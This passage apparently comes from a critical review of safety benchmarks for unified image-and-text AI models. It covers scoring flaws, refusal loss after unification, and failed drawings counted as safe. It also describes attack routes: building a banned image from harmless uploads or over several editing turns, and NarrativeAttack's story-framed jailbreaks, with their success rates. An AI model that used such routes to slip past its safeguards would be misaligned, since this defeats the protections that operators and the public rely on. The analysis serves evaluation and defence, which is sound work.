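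To support the conclusion, one would need to know how many of the outputs that the judge called harmful the model also called harmful. The score mixes this with agreement about harmless outputs. BAGEL shows why that matters. Its attack success rate, averaged over the six tasks it can do, is about 54%. Take 100 outputs, 54 of them harmful, and two imaginary models that judge them:

| | Model A | Model B |
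|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs it calls unsafe (of 54) | 54 | 14 |
| Harmless outputs it calls unsafe (of 46) | 40 | 0 |
| Self-awareness score | 60 | 60 |

Model A catches all 54 harmful outputs, but only because it calls almost everything unsafe. Model B misses 40 of them. Both models could score 60, and a model that called every output unsafe without looking would score 54. We therefore can't tell from the score whether models recognise the harm in what they draw. Lee and colleagues may well have seen individual cases of this, but the score doesn't show how common they are.

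GPT-5's low score may even result from recognising harmful requests. Its attack success rate averages about 21% over the seven tasks, so it could have scored about 79 by calling every output safe. A lower score means it called some outputs unsafe that the judge had marked safe. Many of these may be refusals. Lee and colleagues' definition lets the model's verdict depend on the request as well as the output, so GPT-5 might mark a refused request as unsafe while the judge marks the refusal as safe. If this happened often, GPT-5 lost points for recognising harmful requests, and the trade-off that Lee and colleagues describe between safety and self-awareness would be partly a product of the scoring.

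A model that caught every harmful picture without false alarms would show only that it can spot harm in a finished image, which is easier than knowing in advance what the image will contain. For example, Janus-Pro might be unable to say what "secondary balance units" are, yet still draw a pair of feet when given the phrase and then correctly label the drawing as feet. Aerni and colleagues didn't test this, but their results don't rule it out, so both groups could be right about the same model.

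If a model writes a plan before it draws, a check of that plan can cover only what the model is able to put into words, while a check of the finished picture doesn't have this limit. A tester could compare the two by asking the model before it draws whether the picture would break a rule, then asking again with the finished picture as input. Each time, the tester would need to count the harmful pictures the model catches separately from the harmless ones it wrongly flags.

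## Finding the cause: unification, the underlying language model or better comprehension

A unified model may produce harmful content because unification damaged the safety training of its underlying language model, because that language model had little safety training to begin with, or because the unified model is good at understanding requests and drawing what they describe. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Developers can repeat safety training after unification or choose a safer language model, but they won't want to make a model worse at understanding requests.

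Almost all the evidence about safety training and backbones comes from text answers, while most of the evidence about comprehension comes from generated images, so an explanation that holds for one kind of output may not hold for the other.

### Losing safety training during unification

Peng and colleagues compared several unified models with the language models they were built from. The table shows the share of safe answers to 630 harmful text requests, with no images involved.

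| Model | Backbone | Safe text answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | (itself) | 98.1% |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.0% |
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | (itself) | 96.5% |
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 87.6% |
| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 79.7% |

The margin of error is at most about ±4 points, so all five unified models are clearly less safe than their backbones. But the drop in safety ranges from 9 points for Show-o2 to 47 for BAGEL, and both started from the same language model, so the training recipe must matter a great deal.

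General forgetting doesn't explain the pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.1%, BAGEL 66.7% and Show-o2 49.9%. BAGEL kept most of its backbone's knowledge but lost about half of its safety, while Show-o2 lost more knowledge and kept more of its safety. Some of Show-o2's safe answers may be failed attempts at harmful ones.

To look more closely at the loss, Peng and colleagues examined the first token of each answer. A refusal often starts with a word like "Sorry", so the probabilities a model assigns to its first token indicate whether it is about to refuse. They measured these probabilities for 630 unsafe text prompts and summarized how spread out they were by their entropy,

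$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of its first token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. They also measured the total probability of refusal tokens (the refusal mass) and how far those tokens lead or trail the alternatives (the refusal margin).

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Tar-7B | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.097 | 0.537 | 2.880 |
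| Probability of the likeliest token | 97.1% | 85.7% | 28.7% |
| Refusal mass | 94.2% | 17.3% | 0.002% |
| Refusal margin | +7.544 | −6.409 | −11.918 |

If the entropy uses natural logarithms, BAGEL's is equivalent to an even choice among 18 tokens, while Qwen puts nearly all its probability on one token. If the margin is a difference in log-probability, the odds are about 1,900 to 1 in favor of refusal tokens in Qwen and about 150,000 to 1 against them in BAGEL.

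Peng and colleagues suggest that unification increases the tension between giving precise safety responses and generating varied output. The margins show a large loss of refusals, but the entropy figures are weaker support for this idea, because a model could spread its probability over several ways of starting a refusal and still be safe. Tar-7B's first-token entropy is still fairly low, but its most likely first token usually doesn't start a refusal. Its average refusal mass of 17.3% is hard to reconcile with its very negative average margin unless it still firmly refuses a minority of the prompts and gives refusals almost no probability on the rest.

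The first token is also an imperfect predictor of the full answer. BAGEL almost never favoured a refusal token, yet about half of its text answers were safe. For Qwen, refusal tokens had 94.2% of the probability, but the judge labelled only 27.3% of its answers as refusals. Either the judge labelled many refusals as "safe" instead of as refusals, or the tokens counted as refusals can also start ordinary answers.

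Even a perfect measurement of the first token would not identify the cause, because further training of any kind can weaken refusals if it includes no examples of refusing. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning made vision-language models lose their safety alignment. They use "unification" for the whole process, including changes to the architecture, training data, objectives and weights, and they don't claim to have isolated the effect of any one of these. The experiment also left out Show-o2, which would have been a useful comparison because it kept most of its backbone's safety.

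Results from two other models suggest that the lack of safety training matters more than the ability to generate images. Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images but doesn't generate them, gave safe answers to 98.7% of the text requests. It had been given safety alignment, whereas Peng and colleagues say that unified models generally get none after unification. Chameleon is unified and also had safety alignment, and 99.8% of its text answers were safe. Its MMLU score was 50.8%, about the same as Show-o2's, so a unified model can be very safe on text without being unusually weak at text tasks.

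A cleaner test would give three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same amount of further training. One would learn to interpret images, another to interpret and generate them, and the third to do both while also training on refusals. If the first copy lost as much safety as the second, image generation would not be the cause. This test would measure the effect of changes to the weights. Testing whether a generated image affects the text that follows it would require feeding the image back into the model.

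### What the backbone brings with it

Peng and colleagues also treat Janus-Pro as a case of degradation. It gave safe answers to 63.5% of the harmful text requests, compared with 97.8% for DeepSeek-VL-Chat, a vision-language model from the same company. But Janus-Pro is built on DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base, a language model without safety alignment. DeepSeek-VL-Base is a fairer comparison because it has the same backbone and also lacks safety alignment. The table gives the share of safe answers for three kinds of request.

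| | DeepSeek-VL-Chat | DeepSeek-VL-Base | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had safety alignment | yes | no | no |
| Can generate images | no | no | yes |
| Harmful text request | 97.8% | 64.8% | 63.5% |
| Harmful picture, harmless question | 83.3% | 33.4% | 32.3% |
| Harmless picture, harmful question | 66.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% |

Janus-Pro is about as safe as the unaligned model, DeepSeek-VL-Base, on text requests and harmful pictures. Their refusal rates on text requests are nearly identical, at 39.8% for Janus-Pro and 40.3% for DeepSeek-VL-Base. The large gap between Janus-Pro and DeepSeek-VL-Chat is therefore weak evidence about the effect of unification, because the two DeepSeek-VL models differ by almost as much and neither generates images.

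In the last row, however, Janus-Pro's answers to harmful questions about harmless pictures were 15 points less safe than DeepSeek-VL-Base's, a difference well outside the margin of error. Unification may have contributed, but so may differences in the training data or in how the models process pictures. The comparison is also hard to interpret because DeepSeek-VL-Base scored 23.6% on MMLU, no better than guessing, so some of its safe answers may be safe only because they don't address the request.

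Lee and colleagues provide another kind of evidence about the language model backbone by testing two generations of Show-o. The first was built on Phi-1.5, a small language model, and Show-o2 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attack success rate on UniSAFE rose from 15.5% for Show-o to 54.1% for Show-o2 on typed requests, and from 5.3% to 39.9% on requests that combined a picture with a question. Lee and colleagues suspect that the new backbone is partly responsible, because Qwen models were among the riskiest they tested.

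The two models differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Show-o2 is much larger, processes images differently and answers questions far better. Show-o scored 0.274, close to guessing, on MMMU, an exam with questions about pictures. It may have produced little harmful text because it produced little useful text of any kind. Lee and colleagues didn't test Phi-1.5 by itself, so it is unclear whether Show-o's low rate comes from that backbone.

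Qwen looks risky in UniSAFE but very safe in Uni-SafeBench. The next table shows the share of typed text requests that led to harmful answers on each benchmark.

| Model | Uni-SafeBench | UniSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.0% | 48.7% |
| Show-o2 | 9.7% | 54.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 34.0% | 50.3% |
| BAGEL | 46.3% | 54.5% |

Most of Uni-SafeBench's text requests state the harm openly, while UniSAFE's disguise it. Qwen2.5-VL rarely complies with open requests but complies with about half of the disguised ones. A likely explanation for the results in the table is that unification removed a protection that worked mainly against open requests. The aligned model had much less protection against disguised requests to begin with, so all four models perform similarly on them. The benchmarks also use different topics and judges, which may account for some of the difference between their results.

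A developer choosing a backbone should therefore test it on both open and disguised requests. Qwen would seem an excellent starting point if tested only on open requests, and a developer who used only disguised ones would miss how much safety BAGEL lost.

### Why text safety says little about images

Peng and colleagues' results don't show safer images from models that kept more of their text safety, though we would expect this if damaged safety training caused harmful images. JanusFlow had the least safe text answers of any open unified model (16.2% safe) but the highest share of safe text-to-image results (76.2%). Show-o2 had the safest text answers of any open unified model without safety alignment, but only 65.9% of its text-to-image results were safe.

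None of these models refused an image request, so refusals had no chance to improve the image scores, whether or not they survived unification in text. (The judge's instructions for image outputs also had no separate label for refusals, which may partly explain the zero refusal rates.)

BLIP3-o's developers kept its backbone, Qwen2.5-VL, frozen, so unification can't have damaged the backbone's safety training. As expected, BLIP3-o's attack success rates on UniSAFE's three text tasks were all within about 1 point of Qwen2.5-VL's. But the intact backbone did not make BLIP3-o noticeably safer than other open unified models at generating images. 61.6% of its text-to-image requests led to harmful images, and nearly all of the other models fell between 55.8% and 66.8%.

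Changing the backbone also had little effect on images in the Show-o series. The attack success rate for text-to-image requests rose from 60.6% for Show-o to 65.8% for Show-o2, compared with a rise of almost 39 points for typed text. All three judges rated Show-o2's images harmful more often than Show-o's, so the increase is probably real, but better drawing could easily account for a 5-point rise.

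Peng and colleagues conclude that open unified models are less safe than specialized models, especially on the generation side. However, the specialized models they tested were all language or vision-language models that produce text, not images. Without a dedicated image generator for comparison, their benchmark can't show that unification made image generation less safe.

### When a failed drawing counts as safe

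Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. They compared two diffusion models that only generate images (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster version, Large Turbo) with five unified models: BAGEL, Janus, its successor Janus-Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U.

The study used 1,184 prompts, mostly taken from collections of unsafe image prompts and toxic posts on the forum 4chan. Each model generated ten images per prompt with all external safety filters turned off, for a total of 82,880 images across all models. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful content, checked every image. It had agreed with human labels on 89.2% of a sample of 400. A model's "unsafe score" for a prompt is the share of its ten images that the classifier flagged.

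The unified models generally scored higher, though not always by much. On one set of 30 long, detailed prompts, Janus-Pro averaged 0.613 and TokenFlow 0.300, compared with 0.280 for SD3.5 Large and 0.200 for Turbo.

Leng and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models often failed to draw anything meaningful. Some images were garbled, and others just showed the words of the prompt. To measure this, they took 50 of the 4chan prompts and wrote a harmless version of each, replacing the unsafe words but keeping the sentence similar. The table shows the share of failed images.

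| Prompts | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Large Turbo | Five unified models (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80.0% | 66.0% | 0–4.5% |
| Harmless versions | 75.5% | 66.5% | 0–5.5% |

The diffusion models failed about as often on the harmless versions of the prompts, so a hidden safety mechanism triggered by unsafe words probably doesn't explain the failures. But the failures made the models look safer, because the classifier marked 99.4% of the failed images from unsafe prompts as safe.

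These figures limit how high SD3.5 Large could have scored on this sample. Let $d$ be the share of failed drawings and $q$ the share of those that the classifier flags as unsafe. Even if every successful drawing were unsafe, the average unsafe score $U$ could be at most

$$U\le(1-d)+dq=0.20+0.80\times0.006\approx0.205.$$

BAGEL failed on 4.5% of the unsafe prompts, so its limit by the same calculation is about 0.96. SD3.5 Large could therefore have no safeguards and still look much safer than BAGEL. The limit of 0.205 is approximate because the 99.4% figure combines all seven models, but the two diffusion models produced most of the failed drawings.

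Failed drawings could explain nearly all of the gap for SD3.5 Large but not for Turbo, based on a rough estimate from another run in which Leng and colleagues added a filter for unsafe images. On the full set of 500 4chan prompts, SD3.5 Large scored 0.027 and BAGEL 0.144. If SD3.5 Large succeeded on only 20% of those prompts, its score among successful drawings would be 0.135, close to the 0.151 for BAGEL. The same correction gives only 0.04 for Turbo. Even this estimate may overstate the effect of failed drawings, because Leng and colleagues chose the 50 prompts for their diverse and complex language, and the models may have failed less often on the rest.

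Leng and colleagues attribute the failures to weaker comprehension. That is plausible, but some of the harmless versions were quite simple, such as a sentence about a man hugging the writer's girlfriend. A model that fails on three-quarters of such prompts may be confused by informal wording, or the settings may not have suited it. Running the same requests in ordinary caption style would help distinguish these explanations.

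The diffusion models were less safe on another set of 30 prompts, which used a fixed template styled like typical image-generator prompts. When Leng and colleagues re-scored the images with a second classifier, SD3.5 Large averaged 0.410 on this set and Turbo 0.430, slightly above Janus (0.390) and TokenFlow (0.397). FLUX.1-schnell, another diffusion model, scored 0.490. BAGEL, VILA-U and Janus-Pro scored higher still, from 0.607 to 0.700. The second classifier is less reliable, since it agreed with people on only 73.5% of images, but these results are a reason to doubt the claim that unified models are consistently less safe than diffusion models.

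The strongest evidence for the comprehension explanation comes from translation. When Leng and colleagues translated their 30 long English prompts into Chinese, the unsafe scores of both Stable Diffusion models fell to 0.000, from 0.280 and 0.200. Their images were damaged or unrelated to the request. The models and the intended content were the same, so better safety training can't explain the drop. Janus still scored 0.183 on the Chinese prompts, and VILA-U scored 0.243.

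Those two unified models also scored lower in Chinese than in English. On the English prompts, Janus scored 0.373 and VILA-U 0.460 with the extra image filter, so their unfiltered scores must have been at least that high. They probably understood Chinese well enough to produce some harmful images, but not as many as in English.

Leng and colleagues also tested whether unified models make prompts more toxic while processing them. They asked three of the models to rewrite the long English prompts and measured the toxicity of the rewrites. Average toxicity fell from 0.368 to 0.247 for BAGEL, 0.210 for Janus and 0.117 for Janus-Pro. This counts against the hypothesis, although a written paraphrase may not reflect how a model represents the prompt when generating an image.

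### Does harm rise with ability?

If better comprehension leads to more harmful output, more capable models should have higher attack success rates unless their developers add safeguards. Lee and colleagues report such a relationship, but based on only four models: Show-o, Janus-Pro, BAGEL and UniWorld-V1. They report a correlation of 0.5284 between harmful images and scores on GenEval, a test of image generation, and 0.9634 between harmful text and scores on MMMU, a test of multimodal understanding.

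Neither reported correlation matches the published scores. For images, those scores give a correlation of about −0.28, so the more capable models were slightly less likely to produce harmful images. This is probably because the average image rate covers different tasks for different models. Show-o and Janus-Pro have results only for text-to-image requests, while UniWorld-V1's average includes image composition and multi-turn editing, on which it often produced harmless images. Using only text-to-image requests gives a correlation of about 0.53, close to the reported figure.

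Recalculated from the published text scores, the correlation is about 0.90, not 0.9634. Part of this correlation comes from requests shown as pictures of text, which a weak model may be unable to read. With typed requests alone, it falls to about 0.77. With only four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and neither recalculated value does.

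Uni-SafeBench allows a similar calculation with more models. For the seven open models that refused no image requests, the table compares the share of text-to-image results that were safe with the score on T2I-CompBench, a test of drawing ability.

| Model | Drawing score | Safe text-to-image results |
|---|---|---|
| JanusFlow | 0.318 | 76.2% |
| Harmon | 0.346 | 72.3% |
| Emu3 | 0.346 | 70.8% |
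| Janus-Pro | 0.358 | 66.2% |
| Tar-1.5B | 0.364 | 68.7% |
| BAGEL | 0.375 | 63.6% |
| Show-o2 | 0.392 | 65.9% |

The correlation is about −0.89, which is statistically significant at the 5% level for seven models. The models that were better at generating images produced fewer safe results, as the comprehension explanation predicts. But the safety scores span only 13 points, each has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, and all of them come from one small judge. The larger judge ranked BAGEL very differently, so this pattern may not be reliable.

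For text, the same seven models show the opposite tendency, with higher MMLU scores going with somewhat safer answers. The correlation is about 0.5, which could easily be chance. These results are not good evidence that general ability makes text answers more harmful. The safety training a model received, and how much of it the model retained, seem to matter more.

Qwen-Image is a dedicated image generator that uses a strong language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to process prompts. On UniSAFE's text-to-image requests, its attack success rate was 73.1%, higher than that of any unified model tested. This result fits better with comprehension and drawing quality as the cause than with unification, though it comes from only one model.

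A tester could separate these explanations properly by giving unified and dedicated image models the same unsafe prompts, each paired with a harmless version, and comparing only the prompts whose harmless version every model drew successfully. If the unified models still produced more harmful images, their greater ability to draw the scene would not be enough to explain the difference.

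## Testing requests spread over several images or turns

A request can produce a forbidden picture even when each of its parts is harmless. The parts may be uploaded photographs or sentences typed several turns apart.

### Why checking each part separately fails

Suppose a printing service bans another company's logo, a yellow triangle inside a blue ring, but allows triangles and rings in any other design. A user uploads a drawing of the ring and a drawing of the triangle, then asks the model to put the second shape inside the first, which produces the banned logo.

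A filter that approves or blocks each upload separately can't prevent this without also blocking permitted work. It has to approve both the ring and the triangle, because a second customer wants a square inside the ring and a third wants the triangle inside a hexagon. Approving both shapes lets the logo through. The filter can't use the instruction to tell the requests apart, because all three customers type the same sentence. Better shape recognition wouldn't help either, since the filter already recognises both shapes correctly.

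The service could instead give each part a suspicion score and block requests with a high total. This can work for one banned logo but fail for two. Suppose the service also bans a white star inside a red square, while allowing the star inside the ring and the triangle inside the square. The two banned pictures use the same four shapes as the two allowed ones, so each pair has the same combined score. No threshold can block both banned pictures and let both allowed ones through, so the filter has to consider which shapes appear together.

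A user can also build the logo over several turns by asking for a blue ring, adding a yellow triangle beside it, enlarging the ring, and finally typing "Move it to the middle." A filter that checks only the last sentence finds no mention of any shape. A filter that checks the whole conversation could identify what the picture will show, but not when the user uploads drawings, because the shapes may never appear in the text. As Lee and colleagues note, Wenxuan Wang and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that a series of innocuous edits can turn a harmless image into a harmful one.

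Models rarely refuse such combinations when they answer in text. In Peng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o refused 68.1% of harmful questions about harmless pictures. It refused only 10.5% of requests in which the picture and the question each looked harmless but together invited a harmful answer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the refusal rate fell from 64.5% to 13.1%. The two sets of requests come from different datasets, but the drop is large for both models.

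Even so, more than 90% of both models' answers to the combined requests were safe, probably because a harmless-looking question often has a harmless answer. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't always mean a high rate of harm.

### GPT-5 and Gemini

UniSAFE applies the same idea to images. The table shows how often each route to the same target images produced harmful output.

| Attack success rate | Text-to-image | Editing | Composition | Four turns |
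|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |

Composition and multi-turn editing led to markedly more harm in GPT-5. Lee and colleagues write that this was true of commercial models, but Gemini's harm rate for composition was no higher than its rate for plain text requests.

With 781 targets, the margin of error for a difference between two columns is roughly 4 to 5 points if we treat the columns as independent samples. GPT-5's increase for editing is well within that margin, and its increase for four turns is only just outside it. Some of the changes also differ between judges. The next table gives the change from text-to-image by judge, in percentage points.

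| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 nano | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, editing | +4.3 | +3.6 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5, composition | +7.4 | +14.1 | +3.8 |
| GPT-5, four turns | +6.8 | +2.8 | +5.1 |
| Gemini, editing | +5.3 | +10.1 | +7.3 |
| Gemini, composition | −6.7 | +5.5 | −0.3 |
| Gemini, four turns | +11.6 | +9.4 | +8.7 |

All three judges rated GPT-5's compositions and both models' four-turn results as more harmful. For Gemini's compositions, GPT-5 nano rated the results as more harmful, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated them as less harmful, and the third judge showed almost no change. Whether composition appears to weaken or strengthen Gemini's safeguards therefore depends on which judge is used.

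It helps to split the attack success rate into two factors:

$$\text{ASR}=\underbrace{(1-r)}_{\text{share of requests drawn}}\times\underbrace{c}_{\text{harmful share of the pictures drawn}}$$

where $r$ is the refusal rate. The limits worked out earlier from the risk ratings imply that GPT-5 drew at most 52% of the text-to-image requests and at least 57% of the compositions. So at least part of its increase on composition comes from more requests getting past the service's filters.

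Gemini probably refused fewer compositions as well. Otherwise, the ratings imply that high-risk pictures were over 30 points more common for compositions than for text-to-image requests. If Gemini did draw more of the compositions, a smaller share of those pictures must have been harmful, since the overall rate stayed the same. It may have combined the photographs badly, or in a way that avoided the harm. The unchanged rate is therefore weak evidence that Gemini's safeguards handle composition well.

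The input photographs had all passed Gemini's own safeguards one at a time, yet 43.5% of the compositions still ended in harmful output.

The extra images or turns may not have caused the increases in the first table, since the requests that use them also conceal the target better than the text-to-image requests do. To separate the two effects, a tester could add a text request that conceals the target just as well, such as "a three-sided yellow shape with a round blue border" for the logo. If that request got through as often as the two uploads did, the indirect wording would be enough to explain the result.

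### Why open models show the reverse

Lee and colleagues tested eight open models over four turns. All eight produced harmful output less often than from a single text prompt. The average attack success rate was 37.4% over four turns, compared with 60.2% for a single prompt.

| Attack success rate | Text-to-image | Editing | Composition | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | – | 53.9% |
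| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% |
| UniPic2.0 | 65.3% | 54.9% | – | 42.7% |
| UniLiP | 60.5% | 36.2% | – | 46.7% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% |
| SEED-X | 57.8% | 44.4% | – | 23.0% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 40.2% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

OmniGen2 had the largest drop, from 55.8% to 17.4%. It never refused, so refusals can't explain the drop. It could also draw harmful pictures for more than half of the same targets when given the whole description at once.

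The likely explanation is that failed edits, like failed drawings, count as safe. A model that returns the ring unchanged hasn't produced the banned logo. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often don't understand the more complex instructions.

Failures can build up quickly over several turns. Suppose OmniGen2 needed three successful edits to reach a target, and each edit succeeded independently with probability $p$. Its fall from 55.8% to 17.4% would then require only

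$$p=\left(\frac{0.174}{0.558}\right)^{1/3}\approx 0.68 .$$

Failing at about a third of the edits would be enough.

This simple model doesn't fit every row of the table. BAGEL and UniLiP produced more harmful pictures over four turns than from a single edit, even though four turns give more chances to fail. They may be better at editing pictures they generated than photographs supplied by the testers.

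General editing ability doesn't predict vulnerability to multi-turn attacks well either. BAGEL and UniWorld-V1 have nearly equal scores on the editing test that Lee and colleagues cite (3.20 and 3.26), but BAGEL's attack success rate over four turns was 24 percentage points higher.

A model can also complete an edit without producing the harm, because UniSAFE's last instruction is deliberately vague. In the logo example, "Move it to the middle" could mean the middle of the page. A model that put the triangle there would have followed the instruction and produced a harmless image. The published rates don't show how often this happened.

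Uni-SafeBench offers further evidence for the failed-edit explanation. Its editing instructions are often openly harmful, unlike UniSAFE's, so they mostly test whether a model will make a harmful edit to a harmless photograph. Peng and colleagues tested three models on these requests.

| | BAGEL | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Tar-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text-to-image results | 63.6% | 66.9% | 58.2% |
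| Safe editing results | 45.0% | 52.4% | 85.2% |
| Edits refused | 0% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Edits harmful in view of the request | 50.2% | 45.4% | 12.2% |
| General editing score (KRIS-Bench) | 69.41 | 84.45 | 33.5 |

BAGEL and Gemini were less safe when editing images than when generating them from text. Tar-7B was the least safe of the three at generating images from text but by far the safest at editing, although it never refused. It was also by far the worst editor, so the simplest explanation is that many of its safe results are failed edits, though Peng and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

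Gemini looks slightly safer than BAGEL overall because it refused over a third of the requests. It carried out 64.2% of them, and about 71% of those edits were harmful, compared with 50.2% for BAGEL. Gemini's higher rate of harmful edits fits its higher editing score.

### What a fair test needs

The harmless versions suggested earlier for single requests can also serve as controls here, if they are as difficult as the banned requests. For the banned logo, the control could be a yellow square inside the same blue ring, with the same number of uploads or turns and the same instructions. An easier control, such as recolouring the ring, would make a model that can't produce the banned logo look careful. With invented logos, the tester can check that the difficulty matches by giving both tasks to a model that has no rule against either shape, which should succeed at them equally often.

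Each turn also needs its own score, which records whether the model made the change, refused, or produced the banned content. A single score at the end can't distinguish a model that lost the triangle in the second turn from one that refused in the fourth. It can also miss harm if the logo appears in the third picture but not the fourth, even though the user already has a copy.

Finally, the tester should count successes only among edits the model was able to complete. This needs some care. If completing the last edit means drawing the banned logo, then every completed edit is harmful and the rate is always 100%. The tester can avoid the problem by using the control to decide which targets count:

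$$H=\frac{\text{targets with a completed control and a banned picture}}{\text{targets with a completed control}} .$$

Suppose two imaginary models each receive 100 four-turn requests for banned logos and 100 matching controls. For simplicity, assume that a model produces a banned logo only if it also completed the matching control.

| Invented results, out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
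| First picture drawn correctly | 95 | 100 |
| Still correct after the second turn | 65 | 96 |
| Still correct after the third turn | 40 | 92 |
| Fourth turn refused | 0 | 45 |
| Banned logo drawn in the fourth turn | 24 | 45 |
| Matching control completed | 30 | 90 |

Model A's attack success rate is much lower than Model B's, at 24% compared with 45%, but this doesn't show that Model A is safer. It never refused, and 60 of its sequences had already gone wrong before anyone asked for the forbidden step. Among the targets whose control each model completed, Model A drew the logo in 24 of 30 cases (80%) and Model B in 45 of 90 (50%). If Model A's developer improved its editing and changed nothing else, we would expect its attack success rate to rise towards 80%.

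Both figures are useful because the plain rate measures how many banned logos users can get from the model today, while $H$ measures how well the model's safeguards work when its drawing ability isn't a limiting factor.

$H$ is less precise for weak models because they complete few controls. With 30 controls, Model A's 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Those 30 targets are probably also the easier ones, so a careful comparison would use only the targets whose controls both models completed. Because this excludes many targets, a tester should start with many more than the final comparison will use.

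Another way to deal with failed edits is to score the service's decision instead of the edited image. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) uses EditSafetyBench, a benchmark that pairs safe and unsafe images with three kinds of editing intent across 11 risk categories. It records only whether a system allows the request, refuses it or returns an error. The decisions of four editing systems showed a systematic mismatch between how they handled text and how they handled images. Testers can also check whether a refusal depends on the photograph by changing the photograph and keeping the intent the same.

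Drawing badly doesn't improve a system's score on a test that scores only the decision to refuse or allow a request, but the score also doesn't show whether an allowed edit produced anything harmful. Such a test is most informative for services that sometimes refuse. BAGEL and Tar-7B refused none of Uni-SafeBench's harmful edits, so the test would have rated them the same, even though BAGEL produced harmful edits about four times as often as Tar-7B.

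## Testing requests framed as stories or as history

A user can also keep a harmful request intact and change only its setting, for example by placing it in a story or in the past. NarrativeAttack and PAST2HARM both do this and both involve generated pictures, but the picture is the harmful output only in PAST2HARM. NarrativeAttack's pictures are meant to look harmless and its harmful output is a text answer, so a high success rate for it is not evidence that a model draws harmful images.

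### Harmful questions inside illustrated stories

In *STaR-Attack*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) set a harmful question in a story that the model under test illustrated. They later renamed the attack NarrativeAttack. They tried it on four models, using 520 instructions from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests. They used Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, to label each answer safe or unsafe.

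Guo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each answer addressed the original question. Their relevance-adjusted success rate counts only answers that are both unsafe and relevant. The table gives both rates for AdvBench.

| Model | Asked directly: unsafe | Asked directly: unsafe and relevant | In a story: unsafe | In a story: unsafe and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 12.88% | 4.81% | 94.61% | 72.64% |
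| BAGEL | 38.08% | 13.08% | 92.29% | 57.80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39% | 0.00% | 95.76% | 60.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77% | 0.00% | 88.25% | 42.00% |

The story made all four models much less safe by either measure. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than half of the unsafe answers didn't address the question.

The plain rate can overstate what an attacker gets. When Guo and colleagues ran FlipAttack, an older method that scrambles the text of the question, 61.73% of BAGEL's answers were unsafe but 0% were relevant. The model couldn't read the scrambled text, so it either repeated the question or wrote something unrelated. A classifier can label a repeated question unsafe even though it gives the attacker no new information.

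The adjusted rate may err in the other direction. On HarmBench, Janus-Pro identified the intended question in 79.5% of cases and gave an unsafe answer in 91.25%. Both must have happened together in at least

$$79.5\%+91.25\%-100\%=70.75\%$$

of cases, yet only 41.5% of the answers counted as unsafe and relevant. In at least 29% of cases, then, Janus-Pro found the right question and wrote something unsafe that GPT-4o considered off the point. Perhaps Janus-Pro is just bad at answering. Even when asked directly, it gave unsafe answers to 49.75% of the HarmBench questions, and GPT-4o rated only about a third of those as relevant. Or GPT-4o may be too strict. People would have to rate a sample for relevance to settle this, and the human check covered only safety.

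In that check, two people labelled every answer from Gemini 2.0 Flash. On AdvBench, one labelled 94.99% of the answers unsafe and the other 99.03%, close to the classifier's 95.76%. They agreed on 95.18% of answers, but the kappa calculated from the published figures is only about 0.18 (and about 0.40 on HarmBench). The check supports the claim that most answers were unsafe, but is weak evidence that the individual labels are reliable.

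The number of attempts also matters. NarrativeAttack gets up to four tries at each question and stops as soon as Llama Guard 4 calls an answer unsafe. The same classifier then supplies the final score, so any false alarm along the way becomes a success. If the classifier wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ tries is

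$$1-(1-f)^k .$$

With $f=5\%$, this is 19% for four tries. Errors on the same question probably aren't independent, so the real figure should be lower. In the first version of the study, the first try accounted for most of the attack's success on HarmBench. A single try succeeded 76.75% of the time for BAGEL and 82.50% for Janus-Pro, compared with 89.00% and 92.75% for the full attack.

### Whether the pictures matter

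Guo and colleagues tested whether the story's pictures or its words make the attack succeed on Janus-Pro. They compressed the attack into one turn and gave the model the story in words, in pictures or in both. If the pictures make it succeed, the attack exploits something particular to models that accept images, but if the words do, it is closer to an ordinary text jailbreak. The table also includes the rates for direct questions as a baseline.

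| Unsafe answers from Janus-Pro | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No story, question asked directly | 12.88% | 49.75% |
| Story in words | 74.57% | 75.80% |
| Story in pictures | 72.12% | 74.00% |
| Story in words and pictures | 85.00% | 75.25% |

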